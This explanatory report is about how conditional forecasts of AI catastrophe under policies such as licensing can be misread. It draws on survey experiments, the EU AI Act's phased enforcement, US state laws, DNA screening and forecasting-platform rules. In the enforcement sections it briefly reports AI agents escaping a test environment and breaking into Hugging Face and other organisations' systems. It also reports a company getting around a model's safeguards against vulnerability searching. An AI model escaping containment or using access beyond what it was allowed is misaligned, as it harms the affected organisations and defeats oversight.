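In the complicated cases, the interviewers who were free to explain did so 90% of the time, 39% after the respondent asked for help and 51% unprompted. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) likewise found that people understood questions best when interviewers both answered requests for help and stepped in whenever they suspected a misunderstanding. Their respondents misread terms as ordinary as "living in a house". So inviting a panel of experts to ask about anything unclear would probably catch only some of the misreadings.

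Explanations also made interviews longer, with a median of 11.5 minutes instead of 3.4. In 7% of the cases where interviewers gave explicit information, some of it was wrong, though respondents often still answered correctly.

The complicated cases were designed to be hard, so the 28% doesn't show how often people misread questions in real surveys. For *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) therefore interviewed a national sample of people twice about their own lives. They concluded that misreadings may be common enough to compromise the data, and that testing and rewording questions can't easily eliminate them.

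Political terms are at least as open to interpretation. The survey researcher Tom Smith cites work in which "big government" had four main meanings: a welfare state, corporate power, federal control and bureaucracy. He also found four meanings of "confidence", including trust and capability. "Requires licences" may be worse in one respect, because nobody can explain it to the panel until the researcher decides what she means by a licence, whereas an interviewer could look up the official definition of a half bathroom.

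### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses phrases with fixed meanings to express uncertainty. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate what probabilities its authors meant.

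A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but the median estimate among people who saw no numbers in the sentences was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". The differences between readers had no consistent relationship with their age, sex or attitudes to climate change, so people can evidently read a phrase differently without a political reason.

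Only 6% of volunteers who could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time gave a range for "very likely" that agreed with the table, compared with 3% of those who never saw it. Printing the table's numbers inside each sentence worked better, but it lowered the share of estimates outside the official range only from 53% to 41%. Forecasters who can look up "enforced" in an appendix may not do so, or may look it up without changing their answers.

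The pattern found on one American campus also appeared in 25 samples from 24 countries. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues report that laypeople again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016), summarising the results for the IPCC, reported that adding numbers to the text again brought readers closer to the official meanings.

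Forecasters on an AI panel give numbers, which avoids this problem. But the policy and the catastrophe are still described in words, and vague wording may affect the numbers too. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, which is more precise. Budescu and his co-authors acknowledge that the events also differed in other ways, such as severity, so vagueness may not be the reason.

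### What people add to a hypothetical case

People reading about an imaginary situation fill in whatever the description omits. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, surveyed 3,080 Americans online about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly described the country either as a democracy or as not a democracy. They then asked about ten other characteristics, most of which the basic description didn't mention, including the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier.

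With the basic description, the two groups gave significantly different answers about all ten. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian ally of the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, the reason could be the wealth or alliance they imagined rather than the fact that it was a democracy.

Telling people to think about the situation in general terms did little to solve the problem. Adding details about the country's alliances, trade and military strength made the groups' beliefs about those subjects more similar, but left large differences on others, such as religion and oil. The most effective approach was a story in which the form of government depended on luck. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. One group read that the president dies and the army seizes power, and the other read that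 the president survives and the country remains a democracy.

The same thing happens with workplace policies. In an experiment on whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion, respondents who read that their firm offered childcare also formed different beliefs about the firm from those who didn't. The researchers then told another 1,003 people that the firm allocated childcare places by lottery, and that they had won or lost. This reduced the differences in beliefs but did not eliminate them. Dafoe and his co-authors suggest that winners may have inferred that the firm had many places, and losers may have inferred that it had few.

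Respondents in both experiments treated the condition as evidence about the rest of the world, which is the observational reading. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether Congress adopts licensing resembles the childcare lottery, so it will probably help but may not work completely. Respondents' unstated assumptions don't always change the conclusion. In every version of the nuclear experiment, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the shooting.

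People also change details that the researcher has stated. *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) examines a survey that asked American adults whether they would pay for imaginary health programmes. A respondent who doesn't believe part of a programme's description can accept it anyway, reject the whole scenario and refuse to pay, for reasons unrelated to the programme's value, or replace the implausible detail with her own belief and answer on that basis. The paper calls this last response "scenario adjustment". For example, a man whose relatives had heart disease at 50 may ignore a statement that his own would begin at 70.

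The survey gave the age at which each illness would begin and later asked respondents when they thought they would start to benefit from the programme. Their answers matched the stated timing for 4,133 of 13,884 programmes, or about 30%. They expected to benefit earlier than stated for 59% and later for 11%. For another 1,156 programmes, respondents thought they would never benefit.

Correcting for these beliefs changed the results considerably. One example is the estimate of what a 45-year-old who earns $42,000 a year would pay for a programme that lowers the risk of sudden death by one in a million. The estimate fell from $2.43 to nothing for a risk 20 years away, and rose from $4.57 to $6.10 for an immediate risk.

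The 30% figure is probably an underestimate of how many people accepted the description. The follow-up question asked when respondents would "begin to value highly" the reduction in risk, and someone could accept that an illness starts at 70 and still value protection from it at 60. Cameron and her co-authors concede that the question may not have been ideal.

The programmes were also private purchases, so nobody had to imagine a government enforcing anything. But people answering an AI survey could easily do the same thing. If a question supposes that an agency inspects every large training run from 2028, an expert who thinks this impossible may answer as if the agency inspected only a few. The researcher would then record a low estimate for full enforcement when the expert was estimating the effect of partial enforcement.

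### Evidence from surveys about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. Each participant received one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One gave "future AI advances" as the cause, another gave people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third gave AI advances within the next 100 years. The questions differ in cause and period, so different answers wouldn't necessarily mean that people had misread them. None of the three questions mentions a policy.

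A survey at a Harvard event shows why random assignment is important. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the "future AI advances" question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered the original question. If the audience took "unimpeded" to mean that nobody restrains AI development, they were using something like a frozen baseline, which could explain part of the gap. But they had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so comparing the two surveys can't show how much difference the word made.

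Recent research on forecasting questions has mostly examined ambiguity in how outcomes are decided. One step in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has an AI system judge whether ten imaginary people who saw a question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. This is a useful check on whether somebody can later decide if the event happened, but it doesn't measure what forecasters assume while they answer.

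The experiments on households and climate reports are therefore good evidence that people can interpret a question differently without anybody noticing, but they don't show how many points an AI panel's answers would change. Experts in law or AI know more about the subject than a random telephone respondent, and some spend hours on their forecasts, but "licensing law" is far more open to interpretation than "bathroom". Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the concepts in a question about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to core ideas in AI safety and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried.

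### How different readings inflate disagreement

Suppose a survey asks for the risk of a catastrophe if the United States "adopts" licensing. Half of the panel takes this to mean the president has signed a law, and answers 9% on average. The other half assumes an agency enforces the law, and answers 5% on average. The standard deviation within each half, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, is 1.5 points.

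The variance is the square of the standard deviation. According to the law of total variance, the variance of all the answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

The variance within each half is 1.5² = 2.25. The overall average is 7%, and each half's average is 2 points from it, so the variance of the two averages is 2² = 4.

total variance = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25

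Differences in interpretation account for 4 of the 6.25 units of variance, or 64%. If everyone had read the question the same way, the standard deviation would have been 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

A minority with an unusual reading can also have a large effect. If a tenth of the panel thought of a signed law and everyone else assumed enforcement, the variance of the group averages would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44, which is 39% of the new total of 3.69.

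These calculations assume that the groups differ only in how they read the question. Suppose instead that the people who thought of a signed law are also more worried about AI, and would have answered 7% for an enforced one. If the question had specified enforcement, the group averages would have been 7% and 5%, and the total variance would have been 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The clearer question would have removed 3 of the 6.25 units of variance, or 48%.

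When different readings hide a disagreement, the variance is too low instead of too high. In this example, the two halves of the panel have different views about AI:

| | Risk if the law is only signed | Risk if an agency enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| More worried half | 12% | 8% |
| Less worried half | 8% | 4% |

If the worried half assumes enforcement and the other half doesn't, both answer 8% on average. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 points within each half, the total variance is 2.25. Specifying either reading would raise it to 6.25, because the halves' averages would then be 4 points apart. So if answers spread out after a researcher clarifies a question, she hasn't necessarily made it more confusing.

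### Measuring the problem in an AI survey

A researcher could randomly give each expert one of three versions of the licensing question. The first would say only that the United States "requires licences", the second that no agency enforces the requirement, and the third that inspectors visit developers and fine those who break the rules. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets her attribute differences between the groups' answers to the wording, apart from random noise.

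If the average answer is 9% without enforcement, 5% with it and 7% for the vague version, the experts who saw the vague version may be evenly split between the two readings, or they may all have assumed moderate enforcement. The spread of their answers can help distinguish these possibilities. In the earlier example, an even split gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points, whereas a shared assumption would probably leave it near 1.5.

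Real estimates of AI risk vary much more than this, which makes the experiment harder. If the standard deviation is 20 points and each group has 50 experts, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of

20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points

The random error would be as large as the effect she wants to find. To reduce it to 1 point, she would need 800 experts in each group.

With a smaller panel, the researcher can ask every expert for an estimate under the vague version first, then under both specific versions. Comparing each expert's own answers removes differences between experts in how worried they are about AI generally. But the experts will see what the researcher is interested in, and may give different answers because they think she expects them to.

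Before the survey, she can ask a few people to think aloud as they answer. This may reveal readings she hadn't thought of, but so few interviews can't show how common each one is. Presser et al. note that researchers don't know much about how well such tests work. The half-bathroom question had passed its tests. She should therefore ask about difficult cases, such as a licensing law that Congress passes without funding any inspectors, or one a court suspends after a month.

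After the forecast, the researcher can ask the experts what they assumed. "Did you assume that the law was enforced?" has the same ambiguity as the original question, so it would be better to ask what share of large training runs they expected inspectors to check. Conrad and Schober argue in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* that survey methods usually make misunderstandings hard to detect. A specific follow-up question at least gives the researcher something to compare with her own definition.

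She can also check for the observational reading with what Dafoe and his co-authors call a placebo test. She would ask one random group to suppose that Congress adopts licensing in 2028 and another to suppose that it doesn't, and then ask both how likely it is that a serious AI incident happened in 2027. A law passed in 2028 can't have caused an earlier incident. If the group that supposes adoption gives a higher probability, its members have probably treated adoption as a sign of danger, and their estimates of the risk will reflect this.

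Experts' accounts of their own assumptions may not be reliable. Cameron and her co-authors warn that respondents' beliefs about a programme's benefits may be related to how much they want it. Similarly, an expert might justify a low risk estimate afterwards by saying that she assumed strict enforcement. The researcher can ask her to answer again, this time assuming that nobody enforces the law. If her estimate hardly changes, enforcement probably wasn't the reason for it.

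## What recent AI laws show about enactment and enforcement

A forecaster estimating how strictly an agency would enforce a licensing law can look at what has happened to existing AI laws. The most ambitious of these, the European Union's AI Act, was adopted two and a half years ago. The European Commission has begun to enforce some of the Act's duties, but others don't apply yet.

### The AI Act in stages

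The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first duties began six months later and the rest were to follow in steps until August 2027. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved two of the dates and added a new ban.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
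| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibitions and a duty on staff training begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those providers; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes begin |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition begins, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
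| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would start at a thousand times that amount of computation. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*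 (2026).

Developers had to obey these rules for a year before the Commission could do much to enforce them. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Suppose a researcher had asked in early 2024 for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 "if the EU adopts the AI Act". The condition was met that June and remained true as developers' legal situation changed. In July 2024, no developer had any duty under the Act. In autumn 2025, developers had duties that the Commission couldn't enforce, and in autumn 2026, the Commission could fine them. A forecaster could have had any of these situations in mind, or a fourth that never came about, in which every rule applied on the original schedule.

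The Act's term "high-risk" could also mislead her. It covers software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. The duties most relevant to a catastrophe are those for advanced general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. If she reads that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, she might conclude that it has postponed its protection against catastrophes, when the delay matters much more for a forecast about discrimination in hiring.

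### The postponement

The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the member states and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The new law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

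The Commission had wanted the later dates to be only a backstop, so that the duties could begin sooner if technical standards and guidance were ready. A spokesperson for the Parliament told the law firm Pinsent Masons that legislators chose fixed dates to make the timing more predictable. In early 2026, a forecaster could therefore reasonably have expected the high-risk rules to begin in August 2026, sometime in 2027, or in December 2027.

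The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the problem to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A legislature can order standards and supervisory systems, but passing a law doesn't create them. A licensing law would depend on them too, since an agency needs staff and an agreed way to test models before it can decide who gets a licence.

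The Omnibus also changed what some of the rules require, though "diluted" is a poor description of its effect on the Act as a whole. It did dilute the staff-training duty. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support such knowledge. A narrower definition of "safety component" also takes some products out of the high-risk category, such as those in which AI serves only convenience or efficiency. But the same law added the ninth prohibition. The proposal would also have removed a duty to register certain systems, which negotiators restored. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

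Experts in the Delphi study who counted scheduled laws as "business as usual" would have expected the first high-risk rules to apply for about four of the study's five years. Because of the delay, those rules will apply for less than three.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission started using its new powers within a month. It had a strong reason to, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

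The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have confused the announcement with the sending of the requests.

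In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked developers how they secure their models, test them with outside experts and monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By early November, the companies had answered the August requests, and on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed afterwards.

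If the answers to these requests are unsatisfactory, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission can order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

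By early December 2026 nobody had reported such an order or fine. In late November, campaigners were still pressing for the Commission to go beyond requests (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their open letter to EU leaders asked for model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

Even the word "investigation" has been unclear. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies. Three weeks later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A forecaster judging that autumn whether the EU was enforcing its rules for advanced models could have defended either answer, because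 officials were using legal powers but no company had paid anything or changed a model under an order.

The Act may also not cover the summer's incidents. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, its research exemption covers testing, and the agents escaped during tests. Virkkunen maintains that companies must always report such incidents. If the lawyers are right, even strict enforcement would not apply to some of the activity that prompted it, and the phrase "full enforcement of the AI Act" in a question would cover less than most readers think.

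Governments can also address an AI problem under a law other than their AI law. On 2 December, the first day of the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A count of only actions under the AI Act would exclude this.

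### How many companies comply

Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many companies have a duty and how many fulfil it. For the EU's training-data summaries, there is only a partial count of companies that apparently haven't complied. A year after the duty began, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no summary. Thirty companies would be half of those with the duty if there were 60 in total, or a tenth if there were 300. The share without a summary could also be higher, because Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had also stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, so the count may miss companies that joined the talks but published no summary. Some recipients may turn out to have a good legal reason for not publishing one.

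Even a published summary may not comply, because the law requires it to be "sufficiently detailed". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had to devise a framework for judging whether a summary is clear and comprehensive enough. Two researchers could therefore report different compliance rates from the same published documents.

Safety duties are harder still to check. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In their letter, the campaigners complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, the regulator can't measure whether a forecaster's assumption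 of "90% compliance" is correct.

Lists of signatories can't replace data on compliance. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them label their content properly or how many others should have signed.

### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, while Congress has debated its own. Both state laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires developers to get permission to train a model, so the laws are weak precedents for licensing.

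| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in March 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
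| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |

The phrase "backed by penalties" describes both California's AI law and the EU's, even though their maximum penalties differ greatly. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum for one violation is 0.01% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

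New York's RAISE Act became weaker between its passage and the governor's signature. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. A forecaster who answered a question about the act in the summer of 2025 therefore had a different law in mind from the one New York adopted, even though both had the same name.

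Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. On a question about harm by the end of 2027, a forecaster should give these audits almost no weight, except to account for any early preparations by developers.

### Promises without a law behind them

A short description can make voluntary commitments sound like regulation. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a survey asked about the risk "if leading American developers agree to outside audits", that condition would already be met, but a company could still dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

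Companies can withdraw a promise as easily as they make it. In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. By contrast, the EU's postponement took more than eight months from proposal to law and needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. A statute is harder to reverse than a company policy, but lawmakers can still postpone its dates.

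A company may also do something it no longer promises to do. According to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks to improve safeguards, and now waits 14 days before using a new model. The site gives few details, but if the report is accurate, a forecaster who expected pauses to end with the pledge would have been wrong. It is better to forecast the company's behavior and treat its pledges as one piece of evidence.

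### DNA screening and the 80% threshold

Some policies do little until most suppliers comply. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Almost anybody who wants to engineer a pandemic virus needs synthetic DNA, so refusing an order could stop an attack early.

The US government has relied on guidance and on conditions attached to its own spending. It first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 an executive order from President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. Funding conditions can also influence suppliers abroad. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions a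 German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

But a supplier with no such customers has little reason to screen, because it bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. Even the lower cost puts a careful supplier at a disadvantage if its competitors check nobody. The guide describes how its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. Lawmakers have proposed mandates in the United States, the EU and New Zealand, and the British government has called mandatory screening a priority. As of June 2026, however, IFP knew of no mandate in operation.

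IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers would need to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The estimate comes from a model IFP built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It accounts for whether fear of being caught deters an attacker from ordering, whether he picks a supplier that screens, whether screening catches him, and whether he tries again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% changes almost nothing, while the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60%.

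A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, gives a similar pattern. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, and a supplier that screens recognises a dangerous order 90% of the time. If he tries up to three suppliers and a refusal has no consequences, he fails only if all three catch him:

P(attacker gets the DNA) = 1 − (coverage × 0.9)³

If the first supplier that catches him calls the police and he never gets another chance, the exponent disappears.

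| Suppliers that screen | Success with three tries | Success if the first refusal ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 82% |
| 50% | 91% | 55% |
| 80% | 63% | 28% |
| 100% | 27% | 10% |

With three tries, the first few suppliers to adopt screening have almost no effect. If a refusal ends the attempt, each additional supplier helps equally and there is no threshold. The level of adoption at which screening starts to matter therefore depends on what happens after a refusal, including whether suppliers keep records and whether anybody investigates. The 80% is IFP's target for a system that also handles refusals well, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of DNA screening.

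The estimate also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. If they can, they will use one that doesn't, and even 95% coverage might not stop them. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison supports the idea that uncertainty deters criminals, but it doesn't support the 80% figure, because LoJack worked at a level of coverage where IFP's model finds almost no benefit. This may be partly because somebody who wants to start an epidemic has to succeed only once, while a car thief has to succeed repeatedly to make a living.

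IFP's count of suppliers also shows how coverage would depend on which countries mandate screening. Of roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 25% are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. With full compliance, a US mandate would cover 25% of suppliers, and adding the EU would raise coverage to 36%, still in the range where the model shows little benefit. Adding China would raise it to 69%. To reach 80%, about a third of suppliers in all other countries would also have to screen. If only 90% of suppliers complied with the three mandates, coverage would be 62%.

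Voluntary screening counts towards the total, so an American law could matter more than these figures suggest if many foreign suppliers already screen. But the law would also add less screening at home, because some American suppliers already screen. A forecaster needs an estimate of current coverage in each country, which good screening policy makes hard to get. IFP advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, since an attacker could use them to find those that don't.

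### Estimating from a short record

The EU kept to its schedule for general-purpose models but missed it for high-risk systems, because the high-risk rules depended on standards and national authorities that weren't ready. The reason for the delay is more useful for forecasting than the count of one deadline met and one missed. A forecaster could expect a law that only requires developers to publish documents to begin roughly on time, and one that requires approval by a new agency to slip. Licensing is in the second group, so a delay of a year or more wouldn't be surprising.

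When she averages over versions of a policy, she should also give some weight to an easily overlooked one, in which the law binds developers and officials ask questions but nobody has yet imposed a penalty. The EU's rules for advanced models are roughly in this state as of December 2026. This version might still reduce risk, since a company that has to explain its safety practices to a regulator may improve them first.

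She can infer very little from the absence of fines. Suppose that a strict regulator would fine one developer a year on average and a lenient one would fine one every five years, at random times. The chance of seeing no fine in the first four months is then

strict: e^(−1/3) ≈ 72%

lenient: e^(−1/15) ≈ 94%

If she began by thinking that the regulator was equally likely to be lenient or strict, she would now put the chance that it is lenient at about 57%. That is still too high, because a strict regulator also has to gather information before it can fine anyone.

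More laws would provide less evidence than their number suggests, because legislators copy one another. New York's amended law follows California's closely, so the two are closer to one observation than two. If both work well, that may be stronger evidence about publishing safety plans than about regulating AI in general.

The EU's first requests may have come sooner than they would have in a quieter period. The Commission gained its powers about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when AI safety was in the news and officials had specific events to ask about. A forecaster who treats the Commission's first months as typical may overestimate how quickly a regulator would act under a licensing law that Congress passed without such an incident.

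## How forecasting platforms decide whether a policy condition was met

A forecaster can describe the EU's rules for advanced models as partly enforced, but a platform that uses enforcement as a condition has to answer yes or no. Whoever runs the question decides by reading the resolution criteria, and that decision also determines which forecasts get a score.

### Scoring one branch and cancelling the other

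In February 2023 Metaculus began letting users join two yes-or-no questions into a conditional pair. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that the "parent" question is the condition and the "child" is the outcome. Forecasters estimate the child twice, first supposing that the parent resolves yes and then that it resolves no. Once the parent resolves, the platform scores only the matching forecast, which it treats like any other.

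In Metaculus's example, the parent question is whether Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child question is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value still dropped below $1 trillion, Metaculus would score the 44% forecast against that outcome and ignore the 56% forecast.

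In a Metaculus conditional pair, the parent question (the condition) must have a yes-or-no answer, but the child question (the outcome) can also have a numeric one. Forecasters could therefore use a pair about licensing to estimate how many people AI incidents will kill, but the parent's answer couldn't show that officials enforced the law only half-heartedly.

A conditional market cancels bets, rather than forecasts, when its condition isn't met. In the market about the war in Ukraine, bettors put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone. A trader might pay 18 points for a share that pays 100 points if NATO declares the zone and a launch follows. Under the usual refund rule, the trader gets the 18 points back if NATO never declares the zone.

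| NATO declares a no-fly zone | Nuclear launch | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gains 82 points |
| Yes | No | Loses 18 points |
| No | Yes or no | Gets her 18 points back |

If she believes the chance is 18%, she expects to break even, since 0.18 × 82 − 0.82 × 18 = 0. NATO declared no such zone in 2022, so this rule would cancel every bet, and events that year could not show whether 18% was a good estimate.

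The parent question's deadline also affects which forecasts are scored. Suppose it asks whether Congress will pass a licensing law by the end of 2028, and Congress passes one in January 2029. The platform scores the forecasts for "no licensing", even though the country has licensing for most of the period to 2050.

### The branch that did not happen

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at 8% with licensing and 10% without it, and Congress rejects the licensing bill. In 2050 people can compare the 10% with what happened, though a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Nobody can check the 8%, because it applied only if licensing was enacted. Her risk shift of −2 percentage points depends on both numbers, so no event can confirm or refute it.

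A long record helps to judge a forecaster. If she gives 20% in a hundred conditional forecasts whose conditions are met, about 20 of the outcomes should occur. But the conditions that are met are mostly those that were already likely. If a policy has a 5% chance of adoption, a forecast conditional on its adoption has only a one in 20 chance of being scored. Forecasters therefore have little reason to work hard on such forecasts, and the record will contain few policies as ambitious as licensing. Even a perfect record would support only the observational reading of her forecasts.

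In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Their survey included a check that doesn't require knowing the outcome. The chance of the condition, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe given the condition, can't exceed the overall chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1%, the chance of licensing at 40% and the risk with licensing at 5% has contradicted herself, because 0.4 × 5% is 2%. The forecasters often made this mistake at first, although they had excellent records on ordinary questions. Correcting it makes their answers consistent, but not necessarily accurate.

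### A restriction that did not count

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

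The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes most of what happened that summer. Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from searching for weaknesses in software.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public; Mythos, the version without safeguards, stays with trusted organisations |
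| 12 June | The directive arrives; Anthropic can't tell citizens from foreigners, so it suspends access for everybody |
| 26 June | OpenAI shows GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and delays the wider release at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions on Fable 5, which returns the next day |
| 9 July | Date set for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

The institute ruled that the directive didn't count because it came after the models' release. For Fable 5, this follows from the wording, since the model was released before the directive, though only by three days. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear, because if only trusted organisations had access to it, one could argue that its initial public release had not yet happened.

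The criterion suits a company that is planning a launch and wants to know whether a government might stop it. It also suits a legislator considering a requirement for approval before release, since governments have rarely used that power. Release is the decisive moment for a model with open weights because a government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

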